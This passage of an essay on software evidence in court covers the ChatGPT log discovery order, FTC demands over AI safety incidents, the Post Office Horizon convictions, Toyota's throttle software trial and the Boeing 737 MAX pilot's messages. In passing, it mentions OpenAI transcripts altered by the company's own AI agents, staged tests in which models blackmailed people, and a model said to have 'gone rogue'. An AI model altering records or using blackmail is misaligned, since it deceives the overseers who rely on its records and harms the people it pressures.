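Reading 20 million conversations at a minute each would take one person about 167 working years, so software has to do most of the sorting. Suppose that 2,000 of the conversations are dangerous, and that the software catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It would flag 1,800 dangerous conversations and about 200,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in 100 would be correct. An expert who gave a jury the total number of flags as the number of dangerous conversations would be badly wrong. To meet Rule 702, someone would have to check a random sample of the flagged conversations by hand,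 and a sample of the others to see what the software had missed.

The people who wrote the messages had no part in the lawsuit. To protect them, Judge Wang relied on the small size of the sample, the removal of identifying details and an order restricting the use of the material. *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* calls the last two protections "nonsense" and points out that researchers have repeatedly identified people in supposedly anonymous data. The criticism of anonymity is persuasive, since people tell chatbots about their jobs, illnesses and families in ways that software may not recognise as identifying. The order protects users better, as long as the lawyers and experts obey it.

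*News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs* (Belanger, 2026) reports that the publishers also asked for sanctions against OpenAI and for the recovery of what could be millions of deleted chats.

### Demands from the Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, can demand documents before anyone has sued. On 14 October 2026 it sent civil investigative demands, a type of subpoena, to OpenAI and Anthropic. Curi (2026) first reported the demands for Axios, in *Scoop*. According to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026), an unnamed source told Axios that each demand was more than 50 pages long and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. The source also said the FTC planned to send demands to other AI organisations and make executives testify.

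The FTC acts against unfair or deceptive practices, so it makes sense for it to request marketing and incident records together and compare what a company told customers about safety with what its staff knew. A dangerous test result alone might not break any consumer law, but it could become evidence of deception if the company was advertising its product as safe. OpenAI said it would "engage constructively", according to *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026).

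A company can ask the FTC to narrow or withdraw a demand. If the company still refuses to comply, the FTC must ask a court to enforce the demand. Material that the FTC obtains this way is exempt from public-records requests, so the public may not learn what the companies handed over unless the agency sues, publishes its findings or describes them in a settlement.

Also on 14 October, eight state attorneys general announced lawsuits against OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) found that the states filed separately but used the same lawyers, and that their complaints contain large identical passages. A reporter should therefore not treat the complaints as eight independent investigations, although each lawsuit gives its state a separate chance to obtain records through discovery.

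### What a court can see and the public cannot

A protective order controls what the parties may do with material they exchange in discovery. A judge can grant one for good cause, such as protecting trade secrets or personal information. It typically limits use of the material to that lawsuit, and it may let only lawyers and approved experts see the most sensitive parts. The publishers' lawyers were not free to give a disturbing ChatGPT conversation to a newsroom, even though their clients are newspapers. The Raine family's lawyers could not expect to get access to the sample either.

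Sealing applies to material filed with the court. Americans have a general right to see court records, so a party that wants secrecy has to justify it, usually under a stricter standard than for a protective order. In California a judge must find that an overriding interest outweighs public access, that openness would probably harm that interest, and that no less restrictive measure would work. The sealing must also be as narrow as possible, so a judge might black out a medical history but leave the chatbot's replies visible.

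Some secrecy in these cases protects the family more than the company. OpenAI said it had limited the sensitive evidence it cited publicly in Raine and had given the court the transcripts under seal. Caution is reasonable because the transcripts contain Adam's private messages. But because they are sealed, the public has only the family's excerpts and OpenAI's total of more than 100 referrals, and can't compare them.

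A journalist can ask the judge to unseal a filing, and should ask for specific pages. Documents exchanged in discovery but never filed with the court are much harder to get. Evidence shown to jurors at trial usually becomes public, but if the case settles, protective orders commonly require each side to return or destroy the other's documents.

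## The British Post Office and its computer records

Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 700 British sub-postmasters, the self-employed people who run local post office branches, after an accounting system called Horizon showed money missing from their accounts. ITV News' *Ex-Fujitsu engineer denies hiding Horizon issues at trial* (2024) gives that figure and attributes the apparent losses to errors in Horizon. The Horizon printouts used in court were not forged, but many of the figures on them were wrong.

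### How a shortfall became a crime

The technology company Fujitsu ran Horizon for the Post Office. Whenever a branch sold stamps or paid out a pension, a clerk entered the transaction, and Horizon updated the amount of cash and stock the branch should have. The sub-postmaster regularly counted the cash and stock. If the count came to £5,000 less than Horizon's figure, the Post Office treated £5,000 as missing and usually demanded it from the sub-postmaster.

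Horizon's figure could be wrong even when a branch had counted its cash correctly. At Dalmellington in Scotland in 2015, a screen froze while a sub-postmistress was recording the arrival of £8,000 in cash. She kept pressing the key, and Horizon recorded the £8,000 four times, so its figure for the branch's cash was £24,000 too high.

A branch had to declare that its accounts balanced before it could start the next accounting period. Some sub-postmasters could neither explain a shortfall nor pay it, so they declared cash they did not have, which is false accounting. The Post Office brought most of the prosecutions itself, and it sometimes dropped a theft charge in return for a guilty plea to false accounting. A false shortfall in the computer record could have led to such a plea, so the plea was not independent evidence that the record was correct.

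Even a very accurate system can produce many innocent suspects. Suppose, for illustration, that 12,000 branches each submit 12 accounts a year, and that a software fault creates a large false shortfall in one account in 10,000, or about 14 a year. If another 50 sub-postmasters steal money that year, the Post Office has 64 suspects. More than a fifth of them are innocent, even though 99.99% of the accounts are free of the fault.

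### The presumption that the computer was right

Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required prosecutors in England and Wales who wanted to use a computer record to show that there were no reasonable grounds to think improper use had made it inaccurate. They also had to show that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the record. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) quotes the section.

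The Law Commission, the official body that recommends changes to the law, proposed in 1997 that Parliament repeal section 69 without replacing it. According to the Law Gazette, it thought the section "serves no useful purpose". Parliament agreed in 1999, and the repeal took effect the next year, while Horizon was being introduced in the branches.

Courts then relied on a common-law presumption that a computer was working correctly unless there was evidence that it was not. If a defendant shows that the software may have been faulty, the prosecution must prove that it worked.

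James Christie compared the Law Commission's consultation paper with its final report and thinks the repeal rested on a mistake. Counsel's *The presumption that computers are reliable* quotes his conclusion that the commission "misunderstood, or misrepresented" the main sources it cited in favour of repeal. He says the experts the commission cited all wanted courts to focus on whether computer evidence was reliable.

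### Seema Misra's trial

Seema Misra ran a branch in West Byfleet, Surrey. The Post Office accused her of stealing about £74,000, and she stood trial in October 2010. Unlike most of the defendants, she had her own computer expert, Professor Charles McLachlan. He could describe ways a system like Horizon might create a false shortfall, but he needed Fujitsu's fault records and the branch's full transaction data to find out whether it had done so in her branch.

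He depended on the Post Office and Fujitsu for both. According to The Independent, a Post Office lawyer, Jarnail Singh, asked the Fujitsu engineer Gareth Jenkins in March 2010 to find the "shortest span" of transaction logs that would "disprove or rebut" McLachlan's conclusions. A short span may be enough to answer one of an expert's examples, but a fault that occurs a few times a year could easily fall outside it. Warwick Tatford, the barrister who prosecuted Misra, later called Singh's advice "disastrous".

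Jenkins gave evidence for the prosecution. The jury heard about one known bug, first noticed at a branch in Falkirk, and Jenkins said he had found no sign of it in Misra's data. Fujitsu and Post Office staff had been discussing another bug in the weeks before the trial, but the jury did not hear about it. This second bug could make an account look balanced on the branch's screen while the Post Office's central records showed a discrepancy. It was in a newer version of Horizon, so it could not have caused Misra's shortfall, but it would have shown the jury that Horizon could get a branch's accounts wrong without the sub-postmaster noticing.

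The presumption required Misra to raise a real doubt about Horizon, and the best evidence for one was in Fujitsu's files. Without that evidence, McLachlan's points sounded like speculation. The jury convicted Misra of theft, and the judge sent her to prison for 15 months. Lord Arbuthnot, who campaigned for the sub-postmasters in Parliament, has said she was jailed on her son's tenth birthday, when she was eight weeks pregnant (Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Lord Arbuthnot of Edrom contributions* (2026)).

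Tatford, the prosecutor, later told the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2023) that he had been in charge of "a difficult disclosure exercise that failed", and that he could not see how McLachlan could have worked without considerable help from Fujitsu. Jenkins, the engineer, told the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2024) that he did not believe he had ever seen McLachlan's first report. He has denied hiding Horizon's faults from the court, and ITV News quotes him as saying he "got trapped into doing things I should not have done".

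### A magazine and a former engineer

In May 2009 the trade magazine Computer Weekly published the stories of seven sub-postmasters who blamed Horizon for their losses. Its reporter, Rebecca Thomson, could not inspect the software, but she found people in different parts of the country who described the same problem. The Post Office had told some of them that nobody else was having it.

Seven complaints from thousands of branches justified asking Fujitsu for its fault records, but they could not prove that Horizon was faulty, since anyone accused of theft has a reason to blame the computer. A judge postponed Misra's trial, first planned for 2009, after her side raised the article, and the delay gave her time to find an expert. Later that year Alan Bates, one of the seven, helped found a group that brought the sub-postmasters together.

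Richard Roll worked on Horizon's technical support team at Fujitsu from 2001 to 2004. In 2015 he told the BBC programme *Panorama* that Fujitsu staff could get into branch accounts from their own office and change them without the sub-postmaster knowing. The Post Office had repeatedly denied that this was possible. If Roll was right, someone else might have made a transaction recorded under a sub-postmaster's name, and the record would not show it.

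Roll repeated his account as a witness when 555 claimants, led by Bates, sued the Post Office. Stephen Parker, a Fujitsu manager, contradicted him in a written statement. Roll replied with a more technical description of how Fujitsu staff inserted transactions through a branch's own equipment, and Parker then accepted that they could do it. Fujitsu could check this specific claim against its own systems, which it could not have done with a general allegation of tampering.

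Roll's evidence removed one of the Post Office's main arguments, that only the branch could have created the entries. It did not show that anyone had altered Misra's account, or how often staff made mistakes when correcting accounts. The same weakness in the records, that more than one party could have written them, appeared in the OpenAI transcripts that the company's own agents had altered.

### The error log and the list of bugs

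Fujitsu's support staff kept a Known Error Log, which described faults and how to recognise and deal with them. The Post Office resisted handing over the log in the group lawsuit, arguing that it belonged to Fujitsu and was not relevant. The claimants eventually got thousands of entries and a much larger collection of tickets in which staff had recorded individual problems as branches reported them.

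These documents were much better evidence than anything Misra's jury saw. Fujitsu's engineers had written them to fix the system, years before anyone sued, so they had little reason to exaggerate the faults. The tickets also named branches and dates, so an expert could check whether a fault had changed a real account.

In the High Court's *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* (2019), Mr Justice Fraser had to decide whether Horizon was reliable. The claimants' expert, Jason Coyne, and the Post Office's, Robert Worden, disagreed about the system as a whole, but they drew up a joint table of 29 suspected bugs. For each bug, it listed the relevant Fujitsu documents and each expert's opinion on whether the bug had affected branch accounts. They agreed that they had seen strong evidence of lasting errors in branch accounts from at least 12 of the bugs, and possibly from all 29.

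Fraser went through the table entry by entry, comparing what each expert said with what Fujitsu's staff had written when the fault occurred. The High Court's *Technical Appendix to Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* (2019) contains his reasoning, and the court's *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (2019) lists the bugs and the years in which they affected branches. The number of bugs usually quoted from the case is 29.

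A judge who cannot write software can still decide whether a ticket from a particular year describes a duplicated payment, whether Fujitsu found the cause, and whether anyone corrected the branch's account. Anyone who disagrees with the judge about one bug can look up its entry and argue about that bug alone. Asking two experts whether Horizon is "robust" invites them to argue over how to describe the system.

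Worden had also argued from statistics that bugs were too rare to explain more than a small part of the claimants' losses. Fraser rejected this approach. The rate of bugs across all branches is a poor guide to the rate in the disputed branches, because a false shortfall can itself cause a dispute.

Fraser found that bugs had caused false shortfalls on many occasions, and compared the Post Office's denials to maintaining that the earth is flat. *Note on Potential Appeal of Horizon Judgment* (2019), written for the Post Office, conceded that the company had lost "on virtually every point". The exception was that the judge accepted that the version of Horizon then in use was relatively robust.

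This kind of trial is expensive. Lord Beamish, another of the sub-postmasters' supporters in Parliament, says the Post Office spent more than £100 million on its defence. The claimants settled for £57.75 million, most of which went to legal costs and the investors who had funded the case. A defendant accused of stealing £74,000 could not have paid for such an investigation alone.

### The appeals, the drama and the Act

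The civil judgment did not overturn anyone's conviction. In April 2021 the Court of Appeal considered 42 cases and quashed 39 convictions, including Misra's. It held that the Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon properly or to disclose what it knew, so the defendants could not have had a fair trial. It also called the prosecutions "an affront to the conscience of the court". The other three appeals failed because those cases had not depended on Horizon's figures.

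One document that helped the appeals was advice written in 2013 by Simon Clarke, a barrister working for the Post Office. Clarke had warned that Jenkins knew of bugs he had not mentioned in his evidence to courts, and that the Post Office should no longer rely on him. The people Jenkins had helped to convict did not learn of this advice until 2020.

Appeals went slowly, and by the start of 2024 the courts had overturned only 93 convictions. That January, millions watched *Mr Bates vs The Post Office*, ITV's four-part drama about Bates and other sub-postmasters, including Jo Hamilton and Lee Castleton. More than a million people signed a petition to strip the Post Office's former chief executive, Paula Vennells, of an honour, which she then gave up. Within a week of the last episode, the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had promised a law to clear the sub-postmasters who still had convictions.

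The main evidence had been public for four years, and the drama added almost nothing to it. But the drama helped viewers understand the evidence by showing Hamilton at her screen as the shortfall doubled in front of her. This worked well because a court had already examined the bugs. Viewers could not have told a false version from a true one, and an equally moving drama about a system that worked could have had the same effect.

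The Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act 2024 quashed convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland without individual appeals. Scotland passed its own law. Ministers accepted that the Act would probably clear some people who had stolen, in order to clear hundreds who had not. The Act excluded cases in which the Court of Appeal had already upheld the conviction.

### Whether to restore the old rule

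None of this changed the presumption. In a Ministry of Justice announcement in January 2025, the justice minister Sarah Sackman criticised "no questions asked" acceptance of digital evidence and asked for views on reform by 15 April.

The ministry suggested separating evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts, from evidence that a device merely records, such as text messages and photographs. New rules would apply only to the first kind, which would include AI output. The distinction is sensible but hard to apply. The ministry put breathalyser readings in the second group, although a breathalyser calculates its result. The software that a phone uses to record text messages can also fail.

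In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed a simpler solution in the House of Lords. Her amendment, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), would have brought back section 69. The law reform charity JUSTICE supported requirements of this kind in its briefing *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026). Lord Arbuthnot told the House that Parliament had repealed section 69 partly because the Post Office wanted prosecutions to be easier.

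Baroness Levitt, the minister responsible, replied that the amendment could bring the criminal courts "to a standstill", because it would cover everything from bank software to text messages and doctors' records (Parallel Parliament). In March she said that prosecutors rely on some kind of computer evidence in 90% of criminal cases (Parallel Parliament, *All 10 Parliamentary debates in the Lords on 10th Mar 2026*, 2026). Her best example was a rape case that depends on social media messages. Most companies that hold such messages are abroad, and British police cannot force them to certify that their computers were working.

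Chakrabarti had by then narrowed her proposal so that a court could admit computer evidence that nobody challenged, or that nobody could reasonably challenge, and would need to be satisfied of its reliability only in other cases. This answers much of Levitt's objection. Levitt thought the proposal would still cover routine material such as police body-camera video, and as a former defence barrister she expected defence lawyers to challenge whatever they could. Arbuthnot replied that France, Germany and India are stricter about computer evidence and that their courts still function (Parallel Parliament). Levitt had supplied those comparisons herself but said they needed more work.

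A stronger argument against simply restoring section 69 is that it might not have saved Misra. In 1993 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled that a store detective who knew how the tills worked could satisfy the section without any computer expertise. The Post Office could have satisfied it with evidence from Jenkins, whom it called as a witness anyway. It also won convictions in the 1990s using an earlier accounting program, Capture, while section 69 was in force. According to Beamish (Parallel Parliament), the first of those cases was on its way to the Court of Appeal in March 2026, and the Post Office was opposing the appeal.

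| Proposal | What it would require | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Restore section 69 | Proof that the computer was working, for every record | Huge burden in routine cases; a witness's assurance might be enough |
| Chakrabarti's narrower version | Proof of reliability when a challenge is reasonable | Lawyers may challenge routine records |
| The ministry's 2025 suggestion | New rules only for evidence that software generates | The boundary is hard to draw |
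| Levitt's court rules | More disclosure when a computer record could decide an issue | The presumption stays, and the prosecution must still find the fault records |

Levitt said that respondents to the consultation had not even agreed that there was a problem with the presumption. Some blamed the convictions on prosecutors who withheld evidence. Others wanted a new approach. In *PROBabLE Futures Submission in response to Call for Evidence*, for example, Lawal, Paul and colleagues (2025) considered both section 69 and the presumption outdated.

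Misra's case supports those who blame the failure to disclose, though the presumption made that failure easier. A prosecutor who never has to prove that a system works has little reason to ask its supplier for a list of faults, and cannot disclose a list he has never seen. Baroness Kidron asked Levitt how a defendant could make her case without proper access to the system. Levitt answered that once a defendant raised a real issue, the prosecution would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the computer was accurate. But Misra needed access to the system to raise such an issue.

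The most practical reform would therefore be to make the prosecution obtain and hand over a log of the system's known errors before the defendant has to show anything, whenever a case depends heavily on that system's figures. Fujitsu already had such a log, and the requirement would not apply to a case that depends on a few text messages. Experts had made similar recommendations at the ministry's request. *Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence* (Institute of Advanced Legal Studies, 2020) also called for more money so that defendants could test claims of reliability.

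Levitt chose court rules because the committee that writes them can act faster than Parliament and correct its mistakes more easily. She promised to ask the committee for safeguards and "enhanced disclosure" where computer evidence could decide an issue, and Chakrabarti withdrew her amendment. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) record that members approved draft rules, with adjustments, for ministers to discuss with the peers who took part in the debate.

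The minutes describe the draft as a way to make parties comply with two existing sections of the law on hearsay, one of which requires proof that information a person supplied to a machine was accurate. On that description, the draft would do more for a sub-postmaster whose clerk had mistyped a figure than for one whose software had entered it four times. The committee's next set of amendments, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, made on 29 June, did not change the rules on hearsay.

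## Toyota's software and a Boeing pilot's messages before juries

The judge who examined Horizon went through its suspected bugs one at a time and published his reasons. Jurors hear technical evidence once, usually decide within days and rarely have to explain their verdicts. In 2013 an Oklahoma jury held Toyota responsible for a fatal crash after two experts criticised the Camry's software. In 2022 a Texas jury acquitted a Boeing pilot who had written that he "basically lied to the regulators" about the 737 MAX.

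### The runaway car on television

In Camrys from the 2002 model year onwards, the accelerator pedal controls the engine electronically instead of by cable. Sensors measure how far the driver has pressed the pedal, a computer works out how much power to supply, and a motor opens the throttle, the valve that lets air into the engine. Some drivers reported that their Toyotas had sped up by themselves. Toyota recalled nearly eight million vehicles in the United States in 2009 and 2010 because floor mats could trap the pedal or the pedal could stick, but critics suspected the electronics.

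On 22 February 2010 ABC News showed its correspondent Brian Ross driving a Toyota that David Gilbert, an associate professor at Southern Illinois University, had rewired. The car suddenly accelerated, and Ross had trouble stopping it. During the drive the film cut to the tachometer, which shows engine speed, as its needle shot up. Gawker's *How ABC News' Brian Ross Staged His Toyota Death Ride* pointed out that in that shot the speedometer appeared to read zero and the car was in park.

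ABC admitted the shot came from a parked car. It said Gilbert had been inducing the same fault at the time, and that the camera had shaken too much on the road to film the dial (6abc's *2-second video causes headache for ABC News*). Adweek reports that ABC reposted the video with new footage and an explanation. The acceleration during the drive was real, but the edit gave Toyota an easy reason to attack the whole report.

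The more important question was whether Gilbert's fault could happen by accident. Exponent (2010), an engineering firm working for Toyota, described his demonstration as "intentional circuit manipulation". At a Toyota webcast on 8 March, the engineer Chris Gerdes attached the same circuit to a BMW, a Mercedes, a Honda, a Ford and a Chevrolet, and their engines raced too, according to WardsAuto. His test showed that other carmakers' vehicles shared the weakness, but it did not rule out the fault occurring by accident. Like the staged blackmail tests, the two demonstrations could not show how often the necessary conditions arise.

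NASA later found that Gilbert's theory was less artificial than Toyota had suggested. The theory required two electrical faults in the pedal sensors, each within a narrow range. In a pedal from a car whose owner had complained, NASA found that a tin whisker, a tiny metal crystal that grows from tin plating, had caused the first kind of fault naturally. But NASA found no car with both faults, and warranty records did not show the error codes that such faults would normally leave.

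### What NASA could not rule out

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, had asked NASA in March 2010 to investigate the electronics. NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* (2011) describes the ten-month study. Engineers focused on the 2005 Camry and checked more than 280,000 lines of its software. They also took six cars from owners who had complained and exposed them to strong electromagnetic interference.

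Owners reported unintended acceleration in about one in 100,000 vehicles a year, so six ordinary cars would have had about one chance in 17,000 of prompting such a report in a year. The team therefore looked for ways the design could fail instead of waiting for a car to malfunction. It identified two that might open the throttle without leaving an error code: a double fault in the pedal sensors and a malfunction in the main computer's software. It found no path through the code that would cause the software malfunction.

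NASA concluded that the electronics were not a likely cause of the serious incidents. It also wrote that the lack of proof "does not vindicate the system", because no reasonable amount of testing could show that such complex software had no errors. But when the U.S. Department of Transportation released the study in February 2011, Transportation Secretary Ray LaHood presented the failure to find an electronic cause as proof that none existed. He announced that "the verdict is in" and that there was no electronic cause for high-speed unintended acceleration in Toyotas, adding "Period", according to a newspaper account quoted by IEEE Spectrum.

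### The translator's documents

Betsy Benjaminson, a freelance translator, worked on internal Toyota documents about unintended acceleration and gave many of them to reporters. Corporate Counsel's *Is Toyota Telling the Truth About Sudden Acceleration?* (2013) describes executives, lawyers and engineers struggling to understand why cars were speeding up. Many of the documents were labelled "secret" or "confidential".

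In one case, memos discussed an apparent speed-control fault in a car connected with Japan's imperial household. *Cover-Up*, an article in The Asia-Pacific Journal, reports that Toyota replaced the pedal, the throttle system and the engine computer without finding a clear explanation. The memos are good evidence that Toyota's staff took the possibility of an electronic fault seriously while the company was reassuring the public. They are much weaker evidence that there was such a fault, since engineers who can't explain a problem will consider causes that turn out to be wrong. English-speaking readers also had to trust a translation by someone who had come to believe that Toyota was deceiving people.

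In a 2014 agreement with the U.S. Department of Justice, Toyota admitted that employees had misled customers, concealed the sticking pedals from the regulator and understated the floor-mat problem. The admission made Toyota's denials about software harder to trust, but it covered only mechanical faults and came after the Oklahoma trial.

### Reading the code in a guarded room

Lawyers suing Toyota hired Michael Barr, a specialist in embedded software, the kind that runs inside machines. From January 2012 he led seven engineers who examined the throttle code (Barr, 2013, *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration*). They worked under confidentiality agreements in a secure room in Maryland. Safety Research & Strategies (2013), the consultancy that had commissioned Gilbert's report, describes five cubicles in a space the size of a hotel room. Guards made sure nobody took paper in or out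 or wore a belt or watch.

Barr spent about 18 months with access to the code and wrote a report of some 800 pages, which the public cannot read. A redacted version of the slides he showed the jury, *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, is public, and so is a transcript of his testimony. Outsiders can follow his argument from these, but they cannot check it against the code.

Barr's most serious criticism of the NASA study was that it had relied on wrong information. An electrical disturbance can flip a bit, one of the ones and zeros in a computer's memory. NASA believed that the Camry's memory had hardware to detect and correct such errors. Barr testified that the 2005 model did not have it, and that Toyota had told NASA in an email that it did. NASA's report confirms that its engineers believed the hardware was there, but the public evidence that it was missing is mainly Barr's testimony.

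NASA also wrote that it had unrestricted access to the software source code, but Barr says NASA never received the code for the chip that monitored the main computer. Toyota did not have that code either, because its supplier Denso had written and kept it. A company can therefore give investigators everything it has and still leave them without an essential part of the system, so they should ask which parts came from suppliers as well as whether the company has withheld anything.

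### How one flipped bit could hold the throttle open

The Camry's main computer ran 24 small programs called tasks. Its operating system kept one bit for each task to record whether the task should be running. If an error changed that bit, the task stopped, which engineers call task death.

Barr focused on a task whose real name was confidential, so the jury heard it called Task X. Many times a second, Task X read the accelerator pedal and stored a number showing how far the throttle should open. A separate task read the number and moved the throttle. If Task X stopped while the number meant half open, the throttle would stay half open even if the driver released the pedal.

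Task X also contained the five fail-safes that NASA had described, so the same error could disable both the throttle control and the protection against its failure. A timer was supposed to restart the computer if something went wrong, but Barr said it could not detect the death of most tasks. Restarting the car would bring Task X back and remove the evidence.

The last protection was the monitor chip, which would cut the throttle if the driver pressed or released the brake and the main computer failed to respond. But if the driver already had a foot on the brake when Task X stopped, the chip would not act until the driver lifted that foot completely, which few people would do in a runaway car.

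Engineers working for the plaintiffs deliberately stopped software tasks in test Camrys, and Barr showed the jury the results. One chart showed a test in which the cruise control was set to 68 mph when Task X stopped. The car went past 90 mph, and no fail-safe acted for 30 seconds. His slides also list 15 tasks, out of 24, that stopped without being detected in at least one vehicle test.

The tests were good evidence of what would happen after an error, but not of how often one would occur by itself. The plaintiffs estimated that unintended acceleration would happen somewhere in Toyota's fleet every week or two, or roughly 26 to 52 times a year. NASA had counted 3,054 complaints about Toyotas over 11 years, an average of about 280 a year. Even if every software failure had led to a complaint, failures at the estimated rate would account for fewer than a fifth of the complaints. To win, the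 plaintiffs still had to show that this crash was probably one of those caused by software.

### Whether it happened in Jean Bookout's Camry

In September 2007, Jean Bookout was leaving an Oklahoma highway in her 2005 Camry when she found she could not stop. The car ran down the exit ramp, crossed a road and hit an embankment. Her friend Barbara Schwarz, who was in the passenger seat, died, and Bookout took five months to recover from her injuries.

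No log could show what the software had done, because the 2005 Camry's crash recorder did not store data from before an impact and the engine computer did not keep the errors that Barr's theory predicted. Barr argued that Toyota should have recorded these errors, which is a fair criticism of the design. But the missing records could not help the jury choose between a software failure and a driver's mistake, because they fit both equally well.

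According to Koopman (2014), the plaintiffs' other software expert, Toyota blamed driver error and said nobody had shown a fault in Bookout's car. Barr conceded in his slides that he could not identify the specific software defect "with 100% certainty", but he thought the death of Task X was more likely than not. He had ruled out other causes because inspections found no mechanical fault and photographs showed no sign of a trapped pedal. He also cited evidence that the driver had been alert and braking.

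The plaintiffs' lawyer, Graham Esdale, told Safety Research & Strategies that the verdict rested partly on two skid marks, one 150 feet long and the other 25. He said they showed that Bookout was braking and that Toyota could not explain them. According to the same account, she made them with the parking brake. They are strong evidence that she was trying to stop, but a driver who used the parking brake while mistakenly pressing the accelerator could have left similar marks. Another expert calculated that the car should have stopped sooner with the throttle closed. That suggests the throttle was open, as it would have been whether the software failed or she pressed the wrong pedal.

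David Cummings, a software engineer, later studied the testimony and slides and called Barr's theory technically flawed in *Why every embedded software developer should care about the Toyota verdict* (2017). His main objection concerns where Bookout's foot was when Task X stopped. If it was on the accelerator, moving it to the brake should have made the monitor chip cut the throttle. If it was already on the brake, she had first taken it off the accelerator, and Task X should have closed the throttle before stopping.

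Barr had an answer to each possibility. He said the monitor chip's check was not completely reliable, and that a second memory error could have reopened the throttle. But the check had worked in every relevant test he discussed at the trial, and he identified no second error in Bookout's car. Cummings's objection is persuasive because it uses the plaintiffs' own description of the software. He had not seen the code either, though, and his company has since worked for carmakers. Barr showed convincingly that the Camry's protections had gaps, but his account of this crash was much less certain.

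### What the Oklahoma jury heard about bad code

The jury also heard a lot about the software's quality. Koopman, a professor of computer engineering, criticised Toyota for using more than 10,000 global variables, which are stored values that any part of a program can read or change. He told jurors that five or ten might be acceptable, but "10,000, no, we're done". He had not seen Toyota's code and relied on counts by people who had.

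Cummings tested this standard on software from one of Koopman's own academic projects. He found at least 68 global variables in 8,552 lines, or almost 8,000 per million. Toyota's software had about 10,000 in roughly a million lines. Having many global variables can make software harder to check, but a juror who heard only Toyota's total could not tell how unusual it was.

The number of coding violations also depended on how many rules the examiners applied. NASA checked the code against 35 rules from an industry standard and found 7,134 violations, while Barr checked it against the standard's full 2004 edition and found 81,514. Koopman testified that 30 violations typically meant one major bug and three minor ones. Barr's total therefore implied about 2,700 major bugs, but nobody could tell from that estimate whether any of them had opened Bookout's throttle. Evidence of careless work was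 relevant to whether Toyota had met its duties, but it was a poor substitute for evidence of what caused the crash.

Barr wrote in his slides that Toyota's expert had not rebutted ten of Barr's chapters, including those on the operating system, the fail-safes and the timer. A jury may reasonably give more weight to criticism that a well-funded opponent has left unanswered. That August, before the trial, Toyota had also asked a judge in a federal case to strike out Barr's report for improperly raising a new theory of the defect (Bronstad, 2013, *Toyota Attacks Alleged Evidence of Accelerator Software Bug*). That objection was separate from whether his methods were reliable under Rule 702.

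The Oklahoma jury decided for the plaintiffs in October 2013, awarding $1.5 million to Bookout and the same to Schwarz's family. It also found that Toyota had acted with "reckless disregard", which allowed the jury to consider punitive damages. Toyota settled within hours, before the jury could consider them. Yoshida (2013) reports in *Toyota Case* that this was the first jury in these lawsuits to hear extensive testimony about the source code.

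### The messages about the 737 MAX

Mark Forkner was the chief technical pilot for Boeing's 737 MAX and had an important role in deciding what training airline pilots would need. The aircraft had new software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), that could automatically push the plane's nose down. Boeing originally intended MCAS to work only outside normal flight, and Forkner asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to leave it out of pilot training. In March 2016 Boeing expanded MCAS to also operate at lower speeds.

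That November, Forkner told a colleague in a chat that MCAS was now active at low speed and was "running rampant" in the simulator. He then wrote, "so I basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". The colleague replied that it wasn't a lie, because nobody had told them. Forkner also said the simulated plane was adjusting its own controls "like craxy" [sic] and called its behaviour egregious.

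Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. MCAS had operated shortly before both crashes. Boeing gave the pilot's messages to the Justice Department in early 2019, but the FAA and Congress did not receive them until October 2019, and the FAA then demanded an explanation. Peter DeFazio, who chaired the House committee investigating the aircraft, called the messages a smoking gun, and Senator Ted Cruz read from them while questioning Boeing's chief executive at a hearing. News reports presented them as a pilot's complaint about MCAS two years before the first crash.

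Nobody had to authenticate the messages as experts had authenticated the Biden emails, because Boeing had supplied them and Forkner did not deny writing them. The word "unknowingly" was harder to interpret. It meant that, by his own account, he had not known about the change when he gave the FAA the information. The message could still incriminate him if he understood when he wrote it that the real aircraft had changed and decided not to correct what he had said.

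Forkner's lawyer gave a different explanation in 2019, saying the simulator had not been working properly, and Boeing soon said much the same. If Forkner thought he was seeing a simulator fault, the conversation did not prove that he knew how the aircraft would behave. His statement that MCAS was "now active" at low speed supports the prosecutors' reading, since it sounds like a change in the design. His surprise and his colleague's doubts fit the defence's explanation better. Reporters had both readings from the start, but to choose between them they needed the simulator's fault records and evidence of what Boeing's engineers had told Forkner.

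The same problem could arise if an AI company's employee wrote that a model had "gone rogue" in a test. The cause might be the model or a broken test environment, and outsiders would need the environment's logs to find out which.

### Forkner's trial

A grand jury indicted Forkner in October 2021 on six charges. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Boeing 737 MAX Chief Technical Pilot Indicted for Fraud* says he withheld information about an important change to MCAS from the FAA. Prosecutors argued that he also defrauded the airlines that bought the aircraft. More extensive simulator training could have cost Boeing up to $1 million per plane, according to CBS News' *Former Boeing test pilot Mark Forkner found not guilty of deceiving FAA*.

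Before the trial, the judge dismissed two charges that Forkner had made false statements about an aircraft part. He ruled that MCAS was not a "part" under the relevant law, a reason unrelated to the messages. Gerger Hennessy Martin's *The Boeing 737MAX Criminal Trial* (2022), a presentation by the defence lawyers, lists four remaining counts of wire fraud, the federal crime of using electronic communications in a scheme to cheat someone.

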